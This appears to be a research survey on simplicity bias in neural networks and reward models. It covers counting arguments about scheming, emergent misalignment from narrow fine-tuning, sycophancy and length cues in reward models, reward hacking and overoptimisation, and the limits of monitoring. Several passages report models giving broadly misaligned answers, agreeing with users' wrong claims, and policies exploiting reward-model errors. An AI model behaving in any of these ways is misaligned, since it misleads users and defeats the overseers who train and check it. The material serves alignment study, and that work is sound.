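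One of the defenders says Hubinger thinks good generalisation helps the argument, because it would not be well defined without some preference for simplicity. A stronger claim in the same debate is that good generalisation proves that networks have a simplicity prior. The reasoning is that neural networks generalise well and, if Occam's razor is correct, a learner generalises exactly as well as it approximates such a prior. The experiments by Shah and colleagues contradict this exact match, because a preference for the simpler cue lowered accuracy from a possible 100 per cent to about 95. As with other arguments from success, good prediction also does not show that the bias is towards simplicity. Even if networks were proven to prefer simple functions from images to labels, that would not show which goals are simple for a network.

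The critic also cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023). They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right rather than to the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to correct this, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted those levels. In Marty and colleagues' formula, the new levels gave the rule "go right" a penalty that grew with every example.

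A defender replied that this agent could not scheme, so the experiment is a poor guide to models that can. The difference matters because a successful schemer would also go for the coin in the new levels. More training of that kind would not penalize it, and the outcome would again depend on the network's bias. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), which restates the general form of these arguments, includes the same condition that the conclusion holds only if there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome.

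### Narrow and broad misbehaviour

Experiments on fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, provide some direct evidence about which dispositions networks learn easily. Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one domain often makes it behave badly in others too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data, with 168 questions from outside those domains. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8 per cent of the time, the financial model 34.5 per cent and the sports model 27.3 per cent.

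Two rules fit a training set of bad medical advice: "give bad advice if the question is medical" and "give bad advice". *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) investigated why models learn the broad rule. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones.

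Teaching the model only the narrow rule was difficult. Soligo, Turner and colleagues first mixed in good advice from other domains, which should have made the broad rule fit badly. But the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. Cutting that share to a twelfth removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad advice on fewer than 5 per cent of medical questions.

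Penalizing the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models on questions from other domains did work. With a large enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. The model could therefore represent the narrow rule, even though ordinary fine-tuning did not produce it.

They then compared the narrow and broad solutions in three versions of the experiment. One trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal signals. The other two trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to an otherwise unchanged model, with one adapter much larger than the other. The broad solution did better on three tests:

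- **Efficiency.** Soligo, Turner and colleagues scaled each set of trained weights up and down and measured the loss on the bad medical advice. The broad solution reached a lower loss, and it typically did so with a smaller weight norm.
- **Robustness.** They mixed random noise into the weights by replacing x with √(1 − ε²) × x + ε × y, where y is at right angles to x. The narrow solution's loss rose more at every noise level.
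- **Stability.** They trained a model to the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and continued training on the same medical data. The model went back to the broad solution.

The broad solution also had a lower training loss, which complicates the link with simplicity. In a discussion of the results, one commenter found this surprising, since a simpler rule need not perform better. One of the researchers suggested that the narrow model might sometimes fail to recognise a question as medical and so give a very low probability to the bad answer in the training data. A few such failures can raise the average loss considerably. For example, a model that gives the training answer a probability of 0.9 in 95 cases out of 100 and 0.001 in the other five has an average loss of about 0.45, compared with about 0.36 for a model that always gives it 0.7. The commenter objected that language models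 are very good at recognising medical questions. The researcher had not yet tested the explanation.

Another commenter pointed out that GPT-4o had written the bad advice after a short instruction to be subtly misaligned. A model might learn such an instruction more easily than a rule with a condition attached. If so, the broad rule is simple partly because it resembles the process that generated the data.

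The measures of simplicity also give conflicting results here. The broad solution has the smaller weight norm, but its KL divergence from the original model was about twice the narrow solution's, on both medical and general questions. A small change to the weights produced a large change in behaviour, perhaps because pretraining had already given the model a general concept of misbehaviour that fine-tuning could activate. This explanation resembles Carlsmith's point that a goal adds little complexity once a model has the relevant concept, and it fits Marty and colleagues' suggestion that pretraining makes some rules easier to learn.

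These experiments support one part of the argument about goals, namely that training can give a model a much broader disposition than its data require, and that adding some contrary examples may not be enough to prevent this. They don't show that harmless training leads to harmful goals, because the training data were harmful. The models also didn't scheme, since they misbehaved openly. Soligo, Turner and colleagues leave open why language models develop such an easily activated concept of misbehaviour.

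## Simple cues in reward models

Reward models can also learn shortcuts. A network has to follow the working to tell whether an answer to a maths problem is correct, but it can detect the answer's length, bold type or confident tone without understanding the problem. If the answers that people prefer tend to share such cues, a reward model can predict many of their choices from the cues alone. Length is the best-known example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) recounts that Prasann Singhal and colleagues reported in 2024 that long answers are over-represented among preferred answers in preference datasets. Measurements from 2026 show that recent reward models still respond to length and other cues, although in one controlled test the newer models penalised length instead of rewarding it.

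### Length, hedging and agreement

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available reward models. Four are recent, and most of these rank near the top of RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether reward models score good answers above bad ones. The fifth was released by the OpenAssistant project in 2023 and is built on DeBERTa, an older language model.

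To test the effect of length, they used GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, because a solution can be made longer without changing whether it is right. For each problem, they took a correct and an incorrect solution from a small language model, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had the same model expand the correct solution, to an average of 477 words. A reward model that ignored length would pick the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution was the original or the longer version.

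To test for a bias toward confident tone, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer and measured how far accuracy fell, averaged over four sets of questions. To test for a bias toward agreeing with the user, they took only the questions that a reward model already got right, added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, and counted how often the reward model then picked that answer.

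| Reward model | Picks correct answer, short version (%) | Picks correct answer, long version (%) | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) | Sides with user's wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 |

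The DeBERTa model did no better than guessing when the two solutions had similar lengths, so its 84 per cent on the long versions reflects their length, not skill at maths. The four newer models lost 7.5 to 25 points when the correct solution was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can produce a bias against long answers.

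The newer models do not penalise length everywhere. On the answers in RewardBench 2, which differ in quality as well as length, all five models tended to give longer answers higher scores. The rank correlation between length and score was between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer models and 0.61 for DeBERTa. Longer answers may often be better in RewardBench 2, so the test with fixed correctness is more informative. A small language model wrote the extra text in that test and may have written it badly, but bad padding is a poor reason to prefer a wrong solution.

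The penalty for hedging also applied to wrong answers. On a multiple-choice version of the maths problems, the newer models scored a hedged wrong answer above a plainly stated wrong one less than 6 per cent of the time, although the hedged version is less misleading. The AllenAI model was an exception on one set of general-knowledge questions, where it favoured the hedged wrong answer 63 per cent of the time.

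### Formatting and wording

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, sorted the answer pairs in the original RewardBench by whether the better answer had more or less of a cue, such as length or exclamation marks. The reward model FsfairX chose correctly in 95 per cent of pairs when the better answer was longer, but in only 78 per cent when it was shorter. It chose correctly in 91 per cent of pairs when the better answer had more exclamation marks and 71 per cent when it had fewer. A smaller model, GRM, showed almost no difference for length but was about nine points less accurate when the better answer had fewer exclamation marks.

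Reward models' results on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of answers, show that a larger model is not necessarily less sensitive to style. A reward model with 70 billion parameters chose correctly 93 per cent of the time when the better answer had the more elaborate style, but 52 per cent of the time when the worse answer did. Two models at most a tenth of its size showed similar drops, FsfairX from 88 to 50 per cent and GRM from 87 to 46 per cent. All three were therefore close to guessing when the worse answer had the more elaborate style.

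*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies edits that reverse a reward model's ranking of two answers without changing their meaning or how people rank them. In one test, the researchers appended a warning to the better answer and an assurance of helpfulness and safety to the worse one. For example, this made a reward model prefer an answer with the wrong date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence. In another test, they found the words that most affected the score and had GPT-4o rephrase them, repeating this until the ranking reversed.

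The rephrasing test shows that some paraphrases cause reversals, but not how often ordinary rewording would, because the search stops only when it finds a paraphrase that does. The reversals also do not prove that the reward model used a simple rule. The paper attributes them to features that predict preferences in training but change with the wording, and such features could be complex. The appended assurances are better evidence of a simple cue, because a rule that rewards a few approving words is short.

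Benchmarks can hide this behaviour if they contain the same cues. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns as short programs, then tested which ones predicted the preferred answers in RewardBench 2, keeping only those that also held in data they had set aside. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal multiplied the odds that an answer was preferred by 161. Markdown headers helped predict the preferred answer in the factual questions, as did a teacher-like opening in the maths questions. In the questions that test whether answers stay on topic, length and formatting predicted the worse answers, so a reward model that penalised length would gain accuracy there. For the questions about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the tests.

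These patterns are properties of the benchmark, and Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model uses them. Their experiments on other text classifiers show that a model may not use every pattern in a dataset. They found ten surface patterns in a dataset about logical entailment between sentences, then edited each one out of the text and watched the predictions. This confirmed that BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa, a similar network, on six.

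### Three possible sources

*DynaCF* (2026) describes reward models' reliance on length, formatting and confident phrasing as shortcut learning. But a policy could learn to write long, flattering answers for any of three reasons, and only one is a simplicity bias in the reward model.

The labels may favour the cue. If people choose the longer of two equally good answers, or the one that agrees with them, an ideal learner will reproduce that preference. Its reward model would accurately represent people's choices, though perhaps not what they want on reflection.

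Simplicity bias may lead a reward model to favour a simple cue. Suppose that people choose answers only on quality, but good answers in the dataset happen to be longer. If length is easier for the model to learn than quality, the model may rely on length, just as an image classifier may rely on the background behind a bird.

Or the reward model may have only a slight preference for the cue, which policy training then magnifies.

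The newer models penalize long solutions, which is evidence that the labels matter. "Longer is better" and "shorter is better" are equally simple rules, so simplicity cannot explain why the effect of length reversed, but a change in the training data can. Simplicity may still explain why the networks used length at all.

Agreement with the user is less obviously a simple cue. Fein and colleagues reduced the effects of length and hedging by removing a single direction from a network's internal signals, which suggests that the network represents these cues in a simple form. When they tried the same with agreement, the reward models also became less likely to favor agreement with users who were right. Detecting agreement requires comparing the answer with the user's claim, which is harder than measuring length but may be much easier than checking the facts.

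### Evidence about the labels

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities. Labels from AI systems can have a similar bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used preferences from Gemma, a Google language model, which judged answers under written principles that explicitly discourage sycophancy. The paper fitted a reward model with a separate weight for each item in a rubric, and the weight on sycophancy was positive.

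In that reward model, sycophancy was one of several rubric items and not much easier to learn than the others. Its weight is therefore more likely to come from the labels than from simplicity bias, though it could also reflect a good quality that correlates with sycophancy and is missing from the rubric.

Answers can grow longer even without a reward model trained on comparisons. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which developers trained a policy against written rubrics. Criteria that an answer met by including something carried 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight, and longer answers to the same prompt met more of them. The rubrics themselves rewarded length, so a learner's preference for simple cues isn't needed to explain the longer answers.

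### Evidence about the learner

To isolate the learner's contribution, researchers need labels that are sure to follow quality. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced such labels for three simulated robot tasks. Each task had a known true reward, which they used to label 52,326 pairs of recorded attempts. They trained a reward model on the pairs, trained a robot to maximise the model's scores, and compared this robot with one trained on the true reward.

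| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs (%) | Success after training on the learned reward (%) | Success after training on the true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

The learned rewards were higher for the unsuccessful robots than for the successful ones, so the reward models were at fault, not the robots' training. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, in which a learned reward has low error on held-out comparisons but a policy that optimises it does poorly under the true reward. A follow-up, *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), treats such errors as the reward-learning form of causal confusion, in which a model relies on spurious correlations in its training data.

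In the feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In nearly all the recorded attempts, the spoon approached from the front, where the signed difference (how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, negative if it is behind) ranks attempts almost the same way as distance does. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The signed difference is the simpler rule, but the model could learn it only because the data had few examples where the two rules give different rankings.

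The scratching task gives clearer evidence of a preference for simple cues. Success depends on a combination of contact, force and movement since the last contact. The reward model had all this information but failed to learn the combination, even with more data or a larger network. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added one input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched correctly. The network could have computed this input from the others, but adding it made the right rule much easier to learn. Tien and colleagues suspect that the original network relied on correlations involving only a few variables, though they did not measure how simple the learned function was.

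Noise made the problem worse. When the researchers flipped a tenth of the labels or made the simulated judge less consistent in other ways, the robots did much worse, even though accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5 per cent held-out accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5 per cent that had learned from fewer pairs. Held-out accuracy was a poor guide to which reward model was safe to optimise.

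These were small networks without pretraining, and their inputs were a few physical measurements. For language, the nearest comparison is between the three Skywork models, which went through the same training pipeline but started from different language models. They favoured a user's wrong answer in 24, 31 and 43 per cent of cases, and different labels are unlikely to explain the gap. The smallest model had the highest rate, even though the test included only questions that it could answer. This suggests that the starting model matters, but it does not show that the smallest model agreed more because correctness was harder for it to learn.

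### What policy training adds

Policy training can turn a slight preference into a strong one. The usual objective, which subtracts β times the KL divergence from the average score, has an exact solution when the policy can take any form:

probability of an answer ∝ its probability under the starting model × e^(r/β)

In an invented example, suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false claim 20 per cent of the time. The reward model scores agreeing answers half a point higher than correct ones, and all other differences cancel out. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a half-point gap means that people choose the agreeing answer 62 per cent of the time. The optimised policy agrees 40 per cent of the time with β = 0.5 and 97 per cent of the time with β = 0.1. If the starting model never agreed with the claim, the optimised policy would never agree with it at either setting.

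Shapira and colleagues tested this step separately. For questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When they then applied best-of-n sampling to ordinary answers from a language model, increasing n made agreement more common on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less common on the rest. The reward model stayed the same, so selection alone produced the change.

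They also argue that the error comes from the preference data. Their theorem assumes a reward model that has unlimited data and can assign any scores. If people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds of the choices do. The reward can therefore favour correction even when people prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose that people prefer the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, and the correct answer by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The average log-odds are then (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, so the reward favours correction on average.

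This theorem does not show whether real reward models get their errors from the labels, because it assumes an ideal learner that never needs a shortcut. Shapira and colleagues measured the scores of finished reward models, not the labels behind them, so a preference for agreement on 30 to 40 per cent of questions could come from the labels, the learner or both. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a finding from *Helping or Herding?* that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight length skew in the preference data. That finding also does not isolate the reward model's contribution, because it compares the preference data only with the model after RLHF.

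A direct test would measure how often people choose the longer of two equally good answers, and how often a reward model trained on their choices does the same. If people chose the longer answer 55 per cent of the time and the reward model 70 per cent, the extra 15 points would come from the learner. If the test were repeated with a reward model trained on more comparisons, a bias in the labels should persist, while the learner's preference for simple cues should weaken if quality predicts the labels better than those cues do. None of the experiments described here ran this test on a language reward model.

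### How little a comparison tells

One reason to expect reward models to be especially prone to simple cues is that they receive little information. A choice between two answers provides at most one bit, however long the answers are. A yes-or-no image classifier also gets at most one bit per example, but people usually agree about whether a photograph shows a cat. They agree much less about which of two answers is better, and this noise makes each choice less informative about quality.

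An invented example shows how much this can matter. If a rule predicts a share p of the choices correctly, the cost of encoding each choice with its help is

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p) bits

Suppose that length predicts 60 per cent of choices and quality predicts 75 per cent. The costs are 0.97 and 0.81 bits, so quality saves about 0.16 bits per pair. If the quality rule takes 8,000 bits more to describe, Marty and colleagues' formula puts the switch from length to quality at

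8,000 / 0.16 = 50,000 pairs

With cleaner labels, the switch would take fewer pairs. The figures above would arise if random noise reversed a quarter of the choices and the better answer were the longer one in 70 per cent of pairs. If noise reversed only 5 per cent of choices, quality would predict 95 per cent of them and length 68 per cent. The saving would then rise to 0.62 bits per pair, and about 13,000 pairs would be enough for the switch.

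Another possible reason is that reward models output a single score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose that reducing many human aims to one number discards distinctions that optimisation then exploits. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one might receive the same score. They call this loss of information in the output compression, and it could cause problems even for a learner with no preference for short rules. A single score may also encourage simple cues because a reward model has to rank poems, computer code and medical advice on the same scale. Judging each takes different knowledge, whereas length can be a weak predictor for all of them. Wang and colleagues' account is a hypothesis, and it does not separate this effect from the loss of information.

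Pretraining should have the opposite effect if Marty and colleagues are right that it makes complex rules easier to learn. If the quality rule then took 800 extra bits to describe, 5,000 pairs would be enough. The evidence in *UNMASK* is mixed. RoBERTa, which had stronger pretraining than BERT, relied on fewer surface patterns in the entailment task. But when detecting toxic comments, both networks relied on all ten patterns the method found, including words for particular social groups.

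The calculation also assumes that the network uses either length or quality, but in practice it can use both. If people prefer longer answers even at equal quality, the rule that best predicts their choices includes length, and neither pretraining nor more comparisons of the same kind will remove the bias toward length.

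## Reasons developers give for regularising reward models

To keep a reward model from using simple cues, developers constrain the model itself as well as collecting more comparisons. They give different reasons for different constraints, but most of these reasons support the argument that a constrained model predicts new comparisons better and is therefore a better target for training a policy.

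### The choices and the stated reasons

The most basic simplification is to give each answer a single score. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) justify this on the practical grounds that a model that scores one answer at a time is convenient for policy training. They do not claim that people judge answers on only one scale.

Developers also limit the number of epochs, or passes through the training data. Lambert says they most often train for one epoch, to avoid overfitting. For InstructGPT, OpenAI found that further epochs quickly worsened the loss on held-out comparisons. Weight decay is a standard part of training neural networks, and developers rarely give a separate reason for using it on reward models.

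Developers penalise score margins because the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the chosen answer's lead grows, to 0.007 at five points and 0.00005 at ten. Once a model ranks its training pairs correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its scores. This leaves accuracy unchanged but affects the policy, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, the strength of the KL penalty.

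An information bottleneck limits how much information about an answer can reach the score. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, explain that developers cannot anticipate every cue a policy might exploit, so a general filter is better than a list of known cues. Their own method splits the model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and lets only the first affect the score. A second network tries to predict preferences from the second part, and training removes from that part the information that lets the network succeed.

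Ensembles combine several reward models so that the result depends less on any one model's errors. *Helping or Herding?* found that this reduces the exploitation of errors but does not eliminate it, because the models share some of their errors. Averaging the models' weights into a single model takes less compute than running an ensemble.

Developers give the most specific reason for penalties that target a named cue. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that collecting more data of the same kind cannot remove a spurious correlation, so training has to discourage the model from using it.

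Developers often choose the strength of a penalty without a theoretical reason. Hong and colleagues chose theirs by comparing results. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) raise two penalty strengths from 0.01 to 0.1 during the first half of training and then lower them to 0.06. They call this curriculum learning but do not explain why it suits reward models.

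### A guarantee for deep reward models

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound on the quality of a reward model's top choice:

regret = average over prompts of (true reward of the best answer − true reward of the answer the model ranks first)

Their learner picks, from all ReLU networks of a given size, the one that makes the observed comparisons most probable. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret shrinks at least as fast as

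N^(−s / ((d + 2s)(3 − 2a)))

Here N is the number of comparisons, d the number of inputs, and s the smoothness of the true reward. The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how clear people's preferences are.

The bound depends on three main assumptions:

- **Clear preferences.** The best answer is nearly tied with another on only a small share of prompts.
- **A smooth, bounded reward.** Small changes in the inputs do not make the true reward jump.
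- **Coverage.** The data compare all the possible answers often enough to place them on a common scale.

The size of the network controls how simple the reward model is. A larger network can represent the true reward more closely, but it is also more likely to fit chance patterns in the comparisons. Luo and colleagues balance this classical trade-off with a width that depends on d and a depth that grows roughly as the square root of N.

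With ten inputs (d = 10) and s = 2, halving the bound takes about 128 times as much data if preferences are as clear as possible (a close to 1), and about two million times as much without assuming clear preferences (a = 0). The bound is therefore a strong reason to collect clear labels. However, a language model represents an answer with thousands of numbers, and if d is 4,000, halving the bound takes 2^2,002 times as much data even with the clearest preferences. The theorem gives no useful figure for such a model unless the true reward depends on far fewer dimensions.

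In simulations with ten inputs and 16,384 comparisons, regret fell as the networks grew, stayed low over a broad range of sizes, and then rose. Regret also rose when nearly even preferences replaced some of the clear ones.

These simulations had only two possible answers, so the comparisons could easily cover both. For a language model, the comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. The theorem's guarantee about the model's top choice depends on the assumption that the data cover every answer.

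### A penalty on certainty

Hong and colleagues designed a reward model that reads a few example comparisons and adapts to the preferences they express. For each answer, it outputs a score and a measure of evidence. Two answers together give a probability μ that people prefer the first, which is the sigmoid of the difference in scores as usual, and a total amount of evidence τ. The model treats the true probability z as uncertain and represents it by a Beta distribution, a bell-like or lopsided curve between 0 and 1, with mean μ. The curve gets narrower as τ grows. Training minimises

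loss = −(average of log z) + λ × KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ), uniform distribution)

The first term favours certainty about the choice that people made. The second penalises the model for moving away from a state in which every probability is equally likely. Hong and colleagues prove that, for a single comparison, the loss is lowest at

μ = (1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ)

With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives the preferred answer an 11/12 probability of winning, which is a lead of 2.4 points. A Bayesian who began with a uniform prior would reach the same estimate after seeing one answer win ten times out of ten. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the lead grows. The full method divides λ by the number of examples, so with 16 examples the best lead rises to 5.1 points.

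The penalty most clearly improved calibration. The researchers reversed the preference in some of the examples and checked whether the model reversed its choices equally often. With 32 examples, the average discrepancy was 0.25 without the penalty and 0.10 with it. Accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5 per cent with one example to 70.8 per cent with 64, but an ordinary reward model scored 70.2 per cent without any examples.

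Hong and colleagues conclude that their penalty prevents over-optimisation, by which they mean preference probabilities approaching 1. A policy can still exploit errors in the reward model's ranking. If the reward model ranks a bad answer first, capping that answer's lead in score reduces how strongly training favours it but doesn't correct the ranking.

### A penalty on a named cue

An ideal reward model would give an answer the same score if only its length changed. Training for this directly would take pairs of answers that differ in length and nothing else, which are very hard to write. Wang, Zhao and colleagues therefore penalise something they can measure. They sort answers into bins by length, or by another cue, and minimise

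average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + λ × Σ MMD(scores in one bin, scores in another)

where the sum covers all pairs of bins. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. If long answers tend to score higher than short ones, the penalty grows. Wang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that equal distributions are necessary for the ideal but do not guarantee it.

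They tested the penalty on sycophancy, using questions in which the user suggests the correct answer. They added "Yes, you are right." to the better response 80 per cent of the time and to the worse one 20 per cent of the time. They trained policies and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 93 per cent of prompts. The penalty reduced this to 63 per cent. Another version of the penalty, which compares chosen answers only with other chosen answers and rejected answers only with other rejected answers, reduced it to 20 per cent.

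The second version may have done better because of how the data was constructed. The phrase usually accompanied the better response, so even a perfect judge of quality would give responses with the phrase higher scores on average. Only the first version penalises such a judge. But the second version did worse on film reviews. Policies trained with it classified 55 to 69 per cent of reviews correctly, compared with 70 to 78 per cent for the ordinary reward model and 85 to 90 per cent for the first version. Wang, Zhao and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work.

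Ye and colleagues penalise dependence on several cues, including length, variety of vocabulary, and a language model's ratings of sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. Including helpfulness is risky because developers presumably want the score to reflect it. Their reward model scored 87.8 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for an ordinary model of the same size. On RM-Bench, its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Yet its accuracy was only 46.9 per cent on the hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, so a score can be uncorrelated with each named cue across a benchmark and still favour the wrong style within individual pairs.

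### From held-out accuracy to a training target

The case for these methods usually has two premises:

1. The penalty improves accuracy on held-out comparisons.
2. Better held-out accuracy makes a better training target.

Regularising a reward model often improves its accuracy, though the gains tend to be modest. Yang and colleagues raised accuracy from 67.9 to 70.1 per cent on maths and from 70.6 to 72.3 per cent on dialogue.

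The second premise can fail badly. If two of 100 candidate answers are long but empty, a reward model could rank those two first and order the other 98 correctly. It would misjudge only the 196 pairs, out of 4,950, that include one empty answer and one good one, so it would get 96 per cent of pairs right. But its top choice would always be empty. A much cruder model that separated the better 50 answers from the worse 50 and ordered each half at random would get only 75 per cent of pairs right, but its top choice would always come from the better half.

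How much harm the first model does depends on how hard the policy optimises. Suppose that 2 per cent of the starting model's answers are empty and worth 0, and that the quality of the rest is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-n sampling then gives:

| Answers sampled (n) | Chance that the selected answer is empty (%) | Average quality of the selected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 13 | 0.76 |
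| 35 | 51 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 87 | 0.13 |

The reward model is the same in every row, and so is its accuracy on ordinary pairs. A held-out test weights each error by how often the starting model's answers trigger it. Optimisation favours high-scoring answers, so errors that overrate an answer become more common as n grows. The new cases therefore stop resembling the training cases, even if users keep sending the same prompts.

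Reward models with similar held-out accuracy can produce very different policies. Yang and colleagues compared their method with InfoRM, an earlier reward model with an information bottleneck. On held-out maths comparisons, InfoRM was 66.1 per cent accurate and a standard reward model was 67.9 per cent accurate. The policy trained on InfoRM solved 48.0 per cent of the test problems, while the policy trained on the standard model solved 67.8 per cent. The starting model had solved 66.9 per cent. Yang and colleagues ran InfoRM as a rival to their own method, so its developers might have got better results from it. Accuracy was still of some use as a guide, since the two most accurate reward models also produced the two best policies.

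*Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2024 comparison by Hamish Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy. It also cites a proof by Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) that low average error does not, in general, guarantee low regret. Luo and colleagues can derive low regret from low error because their coverage assumption rules out neglected answers.

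### The scaling results

The standard measurements of overoptimisation date from 2023. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked the large model's score. If D is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the score roughly followed

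best-of-n: D × (a − b × D)

reinforcement learning: D × (a − b × log D)

where a and b depend on the reward model. Under best-of-n, real quality peaks at D = a/(2b) and then declines, although the smaller model's score continues to rise. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally improved the results.

The reward models they optimised against had at most 3 billion parameters, so the fitted values are of historical interest. In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found the same general pattern in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It also appeared in Yang and colleagues' 2026 experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, where the policies trained on the earlier reward models lost accuracy on maths problems during training, and InfoRM's predicted rewards diverged sharply from that accuracy.

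### When one correction creates another problem

Developers could accept all this and still defend penalties on the grounds that they remove the shortcuts a policy would exploit. *Reward Bias Substitution* tests this defence. Its experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a recent reward model, with a penalty for length:

new score = old score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

The researchers did four runs each at λ = 0, 4 and 8. At λ = 8, the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's accuracy on open-ended general-knowledge questions also fell, from 56 to 41 per cent, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became less reliable for predicting which answers were right. Multiple-choice accuracy and sycophancy did not change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and open-ended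 accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the fall in accuracy.

The proposed explanation is that optimisation moved from length to confidence. At λ = 8, dropping a ten-token hedge saves 0.8 points, and reward models already tend to prefer answers without hedges. The explanation is plausible, but confidence rose much less than accuracy fell. Shorter answers may also have left out reasoning that the policy needed, which would lower accuracy without any shift to another cue.

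A theorem in the same paper explains why ordinary tests can miss such failures. Suppose a developer estimates how scores depend linearly on length in a fixed set of test answers, then subtracts that dependence. The corrected scores will have no linear dependence on length in those answers. The theorem describes four situations that are identical on the test answers and differ only in the starting model. After policy training, the correction succeeds in the first, succeeds but strengthens another bias in the second, replaces the old bias with a new one in the third, and only lowers quality in the fourth. No score calculated from the test answers can distinguish the four situations, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer.

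The paper also re-examined a published length correction on five reward models. Across all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, however, the four newest models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before the correction. The correlation within prompts matters more because policy optimisation compares answers to the same prompt.

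None of the 30 published methods in the paper's survey came with enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. The methods did not necessarily all fail. Twelve improved the policies' measured quality, but their evaluations did not cover the other relevant cues. Developers who defend regularisation on the grounds that it removes shortcuts need evidence from optimised policies, because a lower correlation on a benchmark shows only that the score depends less on one cue among that benchmark's answers.

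### Monitoring, fresh labels and limits on drift

Developers' best reply is that they don't have to trust a reward model indefinitely. They can monitor the policy, collect new comparisons as it changes, and limit how far it moves from the starting model.

*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends monitoring by optimising at least two different starting models against the corrected reward model, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in their answers. The paper proves that measuring true quality and every relevant cue before and after the correction is enough to distinguish the four outcomes. In practice, developers can monitor only the cues they have thought of, and they had no measure of true quality to begin with.

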